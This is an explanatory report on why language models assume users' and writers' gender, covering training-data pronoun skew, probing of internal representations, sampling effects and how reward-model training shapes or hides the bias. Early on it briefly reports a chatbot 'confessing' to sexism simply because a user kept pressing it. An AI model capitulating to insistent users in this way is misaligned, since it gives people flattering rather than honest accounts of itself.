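# Gender assumptions about users in language model outputs: where they come from and why they persist

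## What it means for a model to assume someone's gender

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, constantly write to and about people whose gender nobody has stated. A model makes a gender assumption when it ascribes a gender to such a person anyway. The assumption can appear in a single pronoun or influence the advice the model gives. In some experiments, it is detectable only in the numbers the model computes before it writes anything.

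TechCrunch reported one case in November 2025. Sarah Potts gave ChatGPT-5 an image of a funny post, and the model took the writer of the post for a man. Potts offered evidence that the writer was a woman. The model held to its first reading. (It later "confessed" to sexism, which proves little, since a chat model readily agrees with a user who keeps pressing it.)

A model can assume the gender of the person who wrote a text, and in a chat that person may or may not be the user, since people paste in strangers' posts as well as their own emails and diaries. Both cases are within the scope of this report. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short English texts in new styles. One text was by someone who had fallen out with a park warden while hunting. Nothing in it gave the writer's gender, but GPT-4o's newspaper version opened with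 a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. Such assumptions about writers were rare, and were part of a group of stray errors that made up 2.2% of the data.

Kotek and colleagues use "gendering" for assuming a gender that the text does not indicate, and "misgendering" for language that does not match the person's gender identity. The first reply to Potts was gendering by those definitions, and also misgendering if the writer was a woman.

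### Default, inference and disregard

The same "he" can come out of a model for quite different reasons, and discussions of the problem often run them together.

A default assumption is the gender a model assigns to someone when nothing in the conversation indicates one. The *ProText* rewrites used "he" more often than "she" for people with neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker".

A cue is a name, topic, hobby or turn of phrase that statistically goes with one gender more than the other, as hunting does. Subtler features of wording can also be cues. *It's How You Ask* (2026), which studies the wording of requests, counts hedges ("maybe", "sort of") and tag questions as language associated with women, and directness and short declarative sentences as language associated with men. If the model then changes its reply to fit the trait it has inferred, researchers call this implicit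 personalization. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines the term in roughly this way and asks when the practice may be ethically appropriate.

A model can also disregard the gender a user has stated. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) gives the example of a user who says he is a man and talks about clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies. The model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, takes him for a woman.

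Their experiment shows how to distinguish the three. They simulated conversations in which users introduce themselves and then ask for advice over six rounds. Some users give no gender and talk about bread, water and watching movies, so any gender the model ascribes to them is a default. Others give no gender but mention items that research literature links to men or to women, such as beer, and the change from the neutral conversations measures inference. A third group states a gender at the start and then mentions only things stereotypically associated with a different one, which tests for disregard. A fourth group states a gender but sticks to neutral topics, to check whether the model simply loses track of what the user said. The full set, which also covers age, race and socio-economic status, contains 14,000 conversations with three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo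 2 7B.

Nobody can classify a single exchange like Potts's with that confidence. The model's first guess may have been a default, or something in the joke may have served as a cue; only a test with a matched post that lacks the cue could show which. The model's persistence resembles disregard of a stated gender, but only loosely, because Potts was arguing from evidence about who wrote a post, whereas a user who types "I am a woman" is the best authority on her own gender.

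### Pronouns and advice

A model's assumption about gender is easiest to see in its grammar. In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas, a native speaker of Portuguese, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what she should wear to a fancy work event. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts that the model recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, and that when she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that it did not acknowledge the change.

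The switch would not have been visible in English, where "you" and adjectives carry no gender. The first reply is harder to interpret because Portuguese speakers use masculine forms for a person of unknown gender, a convention linguists call the masculine generic. The grammar alone therefore need not reflect a guess about Viégas's gender. The suit is stronger evidence of a guess, and the switch after the dress is clearly an inference from a cue.

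Advice can reflect an assumption about gender without containing a gendered word. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) put 80,000 queries about job negotiations to four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They held qualifications and occupation constant and changed the candidate's first name and the matching pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 in Llama to $15,915 in Claude. When asked to rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate, the models put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. The prompts did not mention children, family or preferences.

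A woman reading her own answer would see reasonable advice. The difference appears only next to the answer a man with the same record would have received, which is why studies of this kind need thousands of paired queries. Because the prompts contained pronouns, a model in this experiment could identify the candidate's gender more or less directly. The experiment therefore measures how a known gender affects the answer, including through the unstated assumption that a woman wants flexible hours, rather than how often models guess gender.

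### How a chat model works, and how researchers read it

An assumption may also leave no trace in the reply. How anyone could detect one there takes some explaining.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the model receives an input, calculates what is most likely to come next and produces an output. More exactly, the model takes the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, and computes a probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again.

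After "A local hunter recently found", the model assigns some probability to each of the tokens for "himself", "herself" and "themselves". Once the software picks "himself", that word becomes part of the model's input for the next step, and later sentences will tend to agree with it. A single pick can therefore determine the person's gender for the rest of the page.

A model's probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In post-training, they use example answers and ratings of answers to turn the predictor into an assistant, a step OpenAI describes as making the model safer and more usable. An explainer from O'Reilly attributes a wrong answer about history to pretraining data and a condescending manner to post-training. It adds that post-training may be the practical fix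 even where pretraining is the root cause. Much of the disagreement about the origin of gender assumptions starts because they resemble both faults, being partly a pattern learned from text and partly a way of treating people.

In an ordinary conversation, the context changes from one reply to the next, but the model is not retrained. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, any stored notes about the user, and the conversation so far. It normally has no separate field for the user's gender, so a correction such as "I'm a woman, actually" adds a few tokens to the context, and the earlier cues remain there too.

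The model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers. These numbers are its internal representation, and they can encode facts about the user that the model never writes out. Researchers look for such a fact by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The probe's output is σ(x·θ), where x is the list of numbers, θ is the list of weights and σ is a function that converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

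The exchange about the dress led Viégas and her colleagues to build probes that read a user's gender from a model's internal representation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that represents each token with 5,120 numbers. Outside researchers can't get these numbers from commercial chatbots, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small open models. The team had language models play users of known gender in 2,400 conversations, added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of each, and trained probes on the representation at the last token. The best probe identified the user's gender correctly in 94% of the conversations held back from training.

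That figure is hard to interpret because, as Neplenbroek and colleagues object, the invented users mostly revealed their gender through stereotypes. A probe trained on them cannot separate what the model assumes about the user from the stereotypes in the conversation. Chen and colleagues also dropped a non-binary category after finding that the generated data conflated non-binary identity with sexual orientation. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their own probes on short introductions that either explicitly stated a gender, including non-binary, or gave no information.

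Those probes detected assumptions that a reader of the conversation would have missed. After simulated users of unstated gender talked about stereotypically female interests, the probes for Gemma and Llama classified them as female significantly more often than after neutral talk. Yet when a user asked "What is my gender?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations, across all models and groups.

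A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal numbers, but not whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's limitations. Two experiments address whether models use the information. Chen and colleagues pushed the representation toward "male" or "female" while the model answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4, acting as judge, matched the paired answers to the right gender for 93% of 30 questions. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations that differed only in whether they contained cues, then asked five open models for movie recommendations. Larger internal differences tended to accompany larger shifts in the recommendations, but unevenly. For female cues, the correlation between the internal difference and the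 shift toward stereotyped films was 0.69 in Qwen3-14B but only 0.26 in Phi-4, which was not statistically significant.

A model's internal representation of gender can even contradict its output. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. For babysitters, the internal signal leaned female, but the models usually answered "male" when forced to guess. The study tested assumptions about people in pictures rather than users, but it suggests that a model's wording doesn't fully reflect what it has encoded.

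### Three views and what divides them

One view is that a model learns its gender assumptions from the text it learns to predict, which associates certain people and activities with men or women. Another emphasizes post-training, which may strengthen, weaken or only hide a learned pattern. A third is that the model infers a probable gender from cues, as any attentive reader does, and that we should judge whether the inference is accurate and whether the model should act on it.

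Explanations of these assumptions differ on three questions. The first is whether models assume a user is a man even when nothing indicates the user's gender, which inference from cues could not explain by itself. The second is why a model can stop relying on a gender the user has stated, when a sound reasoner would give that statement more weight than a hobby. The third is what debiasing can remove and what it only hides. Debiasing here means any change to data, training, instructions or internal representation that aims to reduce a bias.

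## The view that the assumption is learned from text

The simplest explanation is that a model writes "he" about strangers because the text it learned from does. Pretraining makes some version of this almost unavoidable, because developers adjust the model to reduce its prediction error. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "he" in a share p of cases and with "she" in the rest, and the model gives "he" the probability q. Its average error is then −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. A model that learned its text perfectly would therefore reproduce the text's proportions, even where they reflect habit or history rather than the numbers of men and women.

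Whether this view explains a chatbot's behaviour depends on what the training text contains and how much of it carries over to conversations with users. The evidence about what the text contains is much stronger than the evidence about what carries over.

### Pronouns in the training data

The crudest evidence is a count of pronouns. *Llama 2* (2023) reports one for the English part of the pretraining corpus of Meta's Llama 2 models. Of the documents with at least one pronoun from the "he", "she" or "they" families, 50.73% contained a "he" form and 28.45% a "she" form. The proportions are nearly the same in *BeanCounter* (2024), a corpus of business filings, at 48.51% and 29.81%. *MISGENDERED* (2023) gives counts for three public corpora, in which "he" outnumbers "she" by 1.6 to 1 (C4), 2.4 to 1 (the Pile) and 2.9 to 1 (OpenWebText). Nobody outside the companies can repeat the count for the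 leading commercial models of 2026, because their training data is private.

A surplus of "he" is hard to interpret. Reporters and encyclopedia writers have written more about men in public life, and in their text "he" usually refers to a particular man. Other writers use "he" for anyone, and only that use amounts to a default. Another count in *Llama 2* suggests that word frequency alone does not show which gender writers treat as the default. Among documents that use a descriptive term for gender or sex, 50.0% contain "female" and 39.1% contain "male", although "she" is rarer than "he". The paper relates this to what linguists call markedness, in which writers specify the case they regard as special and leave the ordinary one unstated, as when they write "female pilot" for a woman but just "pilot" for a man.

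### People and men in 630 billion words

A better test compares the contexts in which words appear. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, asked whether writers use words for people in the same contexts as words for men. They used the May 2017 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. That edition contains over 630 billion words from 2.96 billion pages, mostly in English.

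They worked with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that summarizes which other words a word tends to appear with. A chat model's internal representation of a word changes with every sentence, but an embedding of this kind is fixed, so "doctor" has one list for the whole corpus. Words that turn up in similar surroundings get lists that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

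cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |u| is the length of u. A value of 1 means two words occur in the same contexts, and 0 means their contexts are unrelated. "Scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

The main study compared 30 words for people, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 words for women. According to the article's *Supplementary online materials*, the words for people had an average similarity of 0.16 to the words for men and 0.14 to the words for women. The standardized difference d divides this gap by the typical spread of the scores. Because the scores vary little from word to word, d is 0.465, which psychologists call a medium effect. For comparison, the association of men with science and women with the arts has a d of 1.24.

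Bailey and colleagues then repeated the comparison with words for what people are like and what they do.

| Words compared with words for men and for women | Number | Lean toward words for men (d) | Extra closeness of words for women to feminine stereotypes (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for people | 30 | 0.465 | not tested |
| Common personality traits | 538 | 0.286 | 0.344 |
| Traits from research on gender stereotypes | 178 | 0.194 | 0.295 |
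| Verbs that take people as subject or object | 252 | 0.264 | 0.544 |

The last column shows an asymmetry that the team had predicted. Psychologists usually find that gender stereotypes mirror each other, with people thinking of men as brave rather than compassionate and of women as the reverse. The corpus shows only half of that pattern. Words for women are closer to feminine traits and verbs than to masculine ones, but words for men are about equally close to both. The effect for women is only just statistically significant for the two sets of traits (P = 0.039 and 0.049). The evidence is much stronger for verbs, and for the overall difference between the two genders in all three tests.

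A model that learned this pattern would assume a person was a man unless some detail seemed feminine. It might also treat as masculine a trait that nobody thinks of as a gender cue. In the *Supplementary online materials*, the three coders who rated each trait agreed that "humorous" is stereotypical of men and "humorless" of women. Humour could therefore have been the cue in the funny post that Sarah Potts showed to ChatGPT, if there was a cue at all.

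The main finding held with embeddings from a different algorithm, GloVe, and with embeddings from biomedical research and clinical notes. It also held after the team dropped masculine generics such as "he" and "man" from the lists, so it does not come merely from the old rule that "he" can stand for anyone. It does not come from men being mentioned more often either, since the words for men in this corpus were not significantly more frequent than the words for women. This is compatible with the pronoun counts because the lists here also include words like "girl", "lady" and "female", and the count of "female" in Meta's corpus shows how such words can narrow the gap. A developer who only balanced the numbers of "he"s and "she"s would leave the association between people and men in place.

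### The habit behind the text

People who write this text also default to "he". *Biased inferences about gender from names* (Gardner and Brown-Schmidt, 2024) asked 457 people in the United States to finish short passages about someone doing everyday things, such as getting up early to walk the dog. When the passage gave only a surname, like Smith, participants wrote "he" 2,616 times and "she" 251 times, and avoided both 325 times. With a balanced set of first names, they wrote "he" 1,572 times and "she" 1,395 times.

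Surnames are not perfectly gender-neutral, because English speakers use them more often for men than for women, particularly at work. But Gardner and Brown-Schmidt also review earlier studies in which the character had a gender-neutral name and no pronouns, and about 75% of readers still called the character male. Some participants may also have used "he" generically, without meaning that the character was male. To check, the researchers ran another experiment in which participants read short stories and then stated each character's gender. They mostly said that characters identified only by surname were male.

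People also write "she" less often than their own estimates would predict. In one study from the same review, people estimated that 49% of bakers are women, while others who continued a story about a baker used "she" only about 30% of the time. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Americans gave Hillary Clinton a 50 to 60% chance of winning, yet in sentences about the next president they wrote "she" around 10% of the time and "they" around half the time. Language models learn from the pronouns people write and have no access to these estimates. Even writers with accurate beliefs about bakers would produce a corpus in which bakers are mostly men.

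The evidence that the default comes from male authors is mixed. Wikipedia's volunteer editors are mostly men, and men may well write more of the public web than women do. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work in which men were especially likely to centre their idea of a person on their own gender. Yet the bias was virtually the same size in biomedical text, where men are overrepresented as authors, as on the web at large, and Gardner and Brown-Schmidt found no significant difference between male and female participants. More text by women would probably change how women are described in a corpus, but it might do less to change whom writers picture when they write "someone".

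If models take their assumptions from text, those assumptions should vary with the kind of text a model is imitating. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. The team asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question, and also had them write scripts for films, videos and podcasts about a person in each role. The models' direct answers mostly agreed with the survey. Across the five general-purpose models, those answers were 44% male, compared with 66% of the protagonists in the scripts. The figure for real film and television is about 75%. Cooks changed most, from 16% male in direct answers to 79% in scripts.

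The 44% depends on converting a five-point scale into percentages, so the three figures can show direction but little else. The shift also varied by language in a way that does not obviously follow from the text account. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba prompts than in English prompts about India and Nigeria, and it was absent in Hausa. Perhaps stories in Hindi and Yoruba feature more men than English stories about the same countries, but the study did not measure that.

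### Languages that force a choice

Many languages make a writer choose a gender where English does not. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) explains that in Polish, verbs and adjectives agree with the gender of the noun, and a masculine noun can refer even to a woman. A model writing in such a language has to pick a form, and its training text is full of masculine generics.

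Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, measured how often language models use masculine generics in French. They collected everyday instructions from four datasets and removed those that referred to a particular man. They gave 10,000 instructions without masculine generics and 4,556 with them to six models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. They used a database of 16,652 French nouns for people to find masculine generics in the answers, then used GPT-4o mini to check each noun in context, because a word like *facteur* can mean either a postman or a cause.

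On average, 27.57% of the models' answers contained a masculine generic when the instruction did not. Many answers did not mention people at all, and among those that did, the rate was roughly 69 to 76%. When the instruction contained a masculine generic, 78.55% of all answers did too. Human answers to the same kind of question were similar. One human-written dataset had a lower overall rate than every model and the other had a comparable rate, but the difference disappeared among answers that mentioned people. Inclusive forms such as *il ou elle* ("he or she") made up less than 1% of references to people in every model and in both human datasets. The models wrote French much as French speakers do, as the text account predicts.

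By convention, masculine generics can include women, but readers tend to take them literally. Doyen and Todirascu describe an experiment in which French and German speakers read masculine plurals as referring to men even for jobs associated with women, such as beautician, while English speakers followed the job's stereotype. A model can make the same mistake about a text's writer. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces Gemini 2.5's reasoning about a French speaker's gender, which describes the masculine plurals *heureux* ("happy") and *tous* ("all") after *nous* ("we") as "a very strong indicator of a male speaker". But a woman speaking for a mixed group would normally use the same forms.

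When a first-person sentence is translated, the gender in question is the speaker's, which makes the case closer to that of a chatbot's user. To translate "I have become a student" into Italian, a system must choose between *diventato* and *diventata*, and the English words don't indicate which is right. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied speech translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose systems trained on a single public dataset so that they could compare each system's preferences with its training text. Where such a choice arose, the masculine form made up 68 to 71% of cases in the training data, depending on the language. To see what one of the systems had learned about language alone, the team replaced the audio signal with zeros. Its preference for the masculine was then 74 to 81%, stronger than in its training data.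 In a second set of systems, with a different design, the preference was 63 to 64%, slightly below the share in their training data, so systems can amplify the imbalance in their data but don't always do so.

Both designs did more than pick the more common form of each word. With the audio restored, the system with the stronger preference often overrode that preference and got 77 to 81% of feminine forms right, against 91 to 94% of masculine ones. Its feminine choices depended more on the voice. In Spanish, hiding up to a fifth of the most influential parts of the recording reversed 60.8% of the feminine forms but only 19.2% of the masculine ones. Conti and colleagues conclude that the systems had learned a general rule that masculine forms prevail, rather than a separate fact about each word. The result is similar to the asymmetry in Common Crawl, in that a person is assumed to be a man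 unless there is evidence of a woman.

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested first-person sentences on a much larger scale, with 24 open models and 30 European languages. In Slovak, "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* if the speaker is a man and *Som emotívna* if she is a woman. For each pair, the team computed the average log-probability per token that a model gave to each version, and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference. For sentences that do not mark the speaker's gender, they added the equivalent of "he said" or "she said".

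Rowe and colleagues treat the preference for masculine forms as a baseline to correct for. They attribute it to masculine forms being more frequent in training data and often taking fewer tokens. They measure how far 16 stereotypes move a model away from that baseline. All the models associated women most strongly with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. The associations grew with model size in every family tested. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, nearly all of them strengthened between the versions with 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

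This finding suggests that gender assumptions are not just a flaw of weak models. A stereotype is a pattern in text, and larger models are better at learning such patterns. The finding may not hold for the masculine default itself, which the study sets aside, or for the far larger commercial models of 2026.

A chatbot that addresses its user in Polish, Hebrew or Arabic often has to make the same choice in the second person, as Viégas found in Portuguese. Researchers have studied this much less than nouns and translations. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), for instance, covers many languages, including Arabic, Hebrew and Spanish, but measures misgendering in summaries.

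### How a mild lean becomes a uniform answer

A chatbot may never write "she", even if it leans toward "he" no more than a text that uses "he" 60% of the time and "she" quite often. This can happen because of how software turns probabilities into words. Suppose that after some neutral sentence a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4, ignoring all other words. If the software always picks the more likely word, it writes "he" every time.

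Software can also draw the word at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p is the probability of "he", the chance of drawing it becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 60% chance of "he" rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Lower temperatures increase the lean further, and a lean that starts out stronger soon becomes almost total.

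| How the software chooses | "He" starts at 60% | "He" starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, T = 1 | 60% | 75% |
| Random draw, T = 0.5 | 69% | 90% |
| Random draw, T = 0.3 | 79% | 97% |
| Always the likelier word | 100% | 100% |

In practice, a model's starting probabilities for different pronouns can be far from equal. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) reports that, without any context, every model tested predicted "he" more often than "she", and "she" more often than "they". The differences were largest in decoder-only models, the design used in today's chatbots.

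The arithmetic also limits what anyone can infer from a chatbot's answers. If a model writes "he" a hundred times out of a hundred, its underlying probability could be 0.99 or 0.51. Similarly, 66% of protagonists were male in the scripts that Kazemi and colleagues generated, but they sampled at a temperature of 0.3. The models' underlying probability of writing a male protagonist may therefore be closer to 50%, and further from the 75% found in film and television.

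### From a corpus to a user

The evidence from Common Crawl consists of fixed lists of numbers for single words, computed from web pages from 2017 that are mostly about third parties. None of it involves a chatbot, so a sceptic can fairly object that similarity of word use does not show what a model will assume about its user.

Modern models do contain associations of this kind, which answers part of the objection. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, examined four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used word pairs such as "she" and "he" to derive a male-to-female direction in the models' internal representations, and measured where 470 first names fall along it. A name's position correlated with the share of women among Americans who bear it, and also shifted with the surrounding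 words. Mentioning "nurse", a job in which 90.9% of workers are women, moved a name toward the female end, and mentioning "comedian" (21.1% women) moved it toward the male end. So these models reproduce associations from the world their text describes, and apply them anew in each context. The link to behaviour was weaker, as a name's position only partly accounted for the models' biased guesses about people's occupations.

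The gap between third parties and users is also narrower than it looks. The Slovak and Italian sentences are in the first person, so a model that prefers the masculine *diventato* for "I have become" has learned something about speakers as well as about people described by others. Chen and colleagues were also able to use probes to read a user's gender from a chat model's internal representation. These findings do not prove that a model's guess about a user who says nothing about their gender comes from the association between people and men, but they show that the components of that explanation are present.

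A correlation between a corpus and a model does not prove cause. The most direct evidence of cause comes from comparing two models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, which share a base architecture and a similar strategy for adapting it to local languages. When writing scripts, N-ATLaS, for Nigeria, shifted 0.75 points toward men on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), while UlizaLlama3, for Kenya, shifted 0.26 points toward women. UlizaLlama3's developers had trained it further on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. It is only one model, its result is at the edge of significance (p = .050), and the two models differ in language as well as in data. Still, the reversal fits the view that models learn the assumption from text, and hardly any other explanation would have predicted it.

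However, the conversations that seem to have reversed UlizaLlama3's gender assumption came late in its training, after the general web text. Data used later in training does not necessarily lean the same way as web text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a large public collection of example answers for post-training, mentions female nouns and pronouns more often than male ones. If models learn their assumptions from text, a model trained on those examples should lean less toward men than its pretraining alone would suggest, and perhaps toward women.

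## The view that later training shapes or hides the assumption

Post-training starts with example answers like those in Dolci-Instruct-SFT. Developers then collect ratings of the model's own answers and train it to produce more of what the raters liked. These ratings may affect a chatbot's choice of pronouns as much as the web pages it learned from.

People who take this view disagree about what the ratings do. OpenAI's measurements suggest that the ratings remove most of the bias. Other researchers think the ratings have overcorrected some models, which now tend to treat a child who loves football as a girl. A third possibility is that the training mainly changes how a model answers direct questions about gender and leaves the underlying associations unchanged.

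### From a rater's choice to a pronoun

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They then adjust the chatbot to favour answers with high rewards. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) explains that they often do this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization.

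A model trained for reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and an answer y, they look for the model π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model, and the average is over the answers that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

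The best possible π has a simple form. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β times the average of log(π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β))). Apart from a constant, that is −β times the divergence between π and a model whose probabilities are proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). A divergence can't fall below zero, so π does best by matching that model exactly:

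π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Now take two answers that differ only in their pronoun, and divide one probability by the other:

π(he) / π(she) = π₀(he) / π₀(she) × exp((r(he) − r(she)) / β)

If raters don't care which pronoun an answer uses, the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the starting ratio doesn't change. A model that starts at 80:20 stays there, however many ratings the developers collect. The model reaches 50:50 only if the reward for "she" is higher by enough to cancel the ratio of 4. That requires exp(gap / β) = 4, so the gap must be β ln 4, or about 1.39β.

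This is less than it sounds. Reward models usually rest on the assumption that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the same function that linear probes use. If β is 0.1, a common setting, a gap of β ln 4 corresponds to raters choosing the "she" version in just 53.5% of comparisons. Small changes in the raters' preference then have large effects on a model that starts at 80:20:

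| How often raters pick "she" over "he" | How often the trained model writes "she" |
|---|---|
| 45% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 53.5% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 94% |

Raters with a slight, well-meant preference for "she" could produce a model that hardly ever writes "he". Real training only approaches this extreme, because developers usually stop before the model reaches it, the reward model scores whole answers rather than pronouns, and what the model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. The starting model has usually already been trained on example answers, so the ratio of "she" to "he" that survives is the one produced by that training, which may differ from the ratio in the pretraining text.

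Raters may also dislike both "he" and "she" when nothing in the prompt supports either. Suppose a model starts at 60% "he", 15% "she" and 25% "they", and training rewards neutral wording enough to multiply its odds against each of the others by 20. The model then writes "they" 87% of the time, but "he" still outnumbers "she" by 4 to 1 in the remaining cases, so the assumption is rarer but just as skewed. Reward models do seem to prefer neutral wording. In one test in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), all five preferred it to both gendered versions, although one, INF-ORM-70B, only just preferred it to the female version.

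### What raters and reward models reward

Outsiders know little about who rates the outputs of commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists training data from users and from "human trainers and researchers", but does not describe those people further. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt found no significant difference between men's and women's tendency to write "he", so a panel of raters with equal numbers of men and women might not change much.

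The design of the comparison probably matters more. A rater who judges two answers to a user called Ashley does not see what the model would have told Anthony. If both answers recommend a modest salary target, the rater can only pick the better-written one. Ratings can therefore correct a sexist remark, which is visible in a single answer, much more easily than the salary gaps that Born and colleagues found by comparing thousands of pairs.

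Reward models have biases of their own. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* trained them on various open datasets of ratings, then put short phrases naming a demographic group in front of the answers. The rewards showed gender and racial bias, in patterns that varied by dataset. According to the paper, nobody had previously studied bias in reward models used for this kind of training. To reduce the bias, it proposes adding modified examples to the ratings data.

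*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the gender in the prompt. The reward model gave the identical answer a higher reward under the male prompt in 73.8% of comparisons, and the average difference was 0.236 on the model's scale.

That result has no effect on the trained model's behavior, because in the formula above, a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor and cancels out. A less conspicuous finding in the paper matters more. Answers sampled under the male prompt gained 0.379 from the male version of the prompt, while answers sampled under the female prompt gained only 0.088 from it. Half the difference, about 0.15, is a bonus that each answer gets for appearing under the prompt it came from. This bonus does not cancel out, so training on such rewards would push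 a chatbot to give men and women different answers, even if no rater had asked for that. Part of the bonus may have a harmless explanation, since an answer that mentions the user's gender fits only one of the prompts.

Some of these preferences may come from the reward model's pretraining rather than from raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. Three of the reward models in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, are adaptations of Meta's Llama. A reward model built this way is likely to inherit biases from pretraining, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) states, so the text that taught a chatbot to write "he" can also influence the scores that are supposed to correct it.

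Better reward models will not necessarily fix this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared 24 models on RewardBench, a standard test of how well a reward model's scores match good judgements. Higher scores on the test were associated with less stereotyping by race and religion, but not by gender.

### Ashley, Anthony and the evidence for a reduction

The strongest evidence that later training reduces bias comes from OpenAI, which has access to real conversations and its own unfinished models. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness toward the person using the chatbot, while most earlier work had studied fairness toward people a system ranks, such as job applicants. ChatGPT can store a user's name. The researchers took the first message of a stored chat and had the model answer it again as if the user had a different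 name. They couldn't replay whole chats because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

One message from a public collection of chats asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT leaned toward education when the user was named Ashley and engineering when the user was named Anthony. The difference disappeared when the message asked for "some" projects instead of "5". An effect this sensitive to wording can't be established from one answer, or even from one prompt.

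The team therefore used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers to the same message, one for a name common among women and one for a name common among men, and to label whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Ashley will sometimes get kindergarten projects and Anthony circuits by chance, so the team subtracted the rate of reversed pairs, in which Ashley gets the circuits, to find the net rate of harmful stereotypes. Ratings from a varied, gender-balanced group of people mostly matched GPT-4o's labels for gender stereotypes, but less so for racial ones.

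Across random English messages, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It varied a good deal between the 66 tasks the team identified, which together cover about a third of messages. Writing a story had the highest rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2% on that task, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The team found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of answers to men and women.

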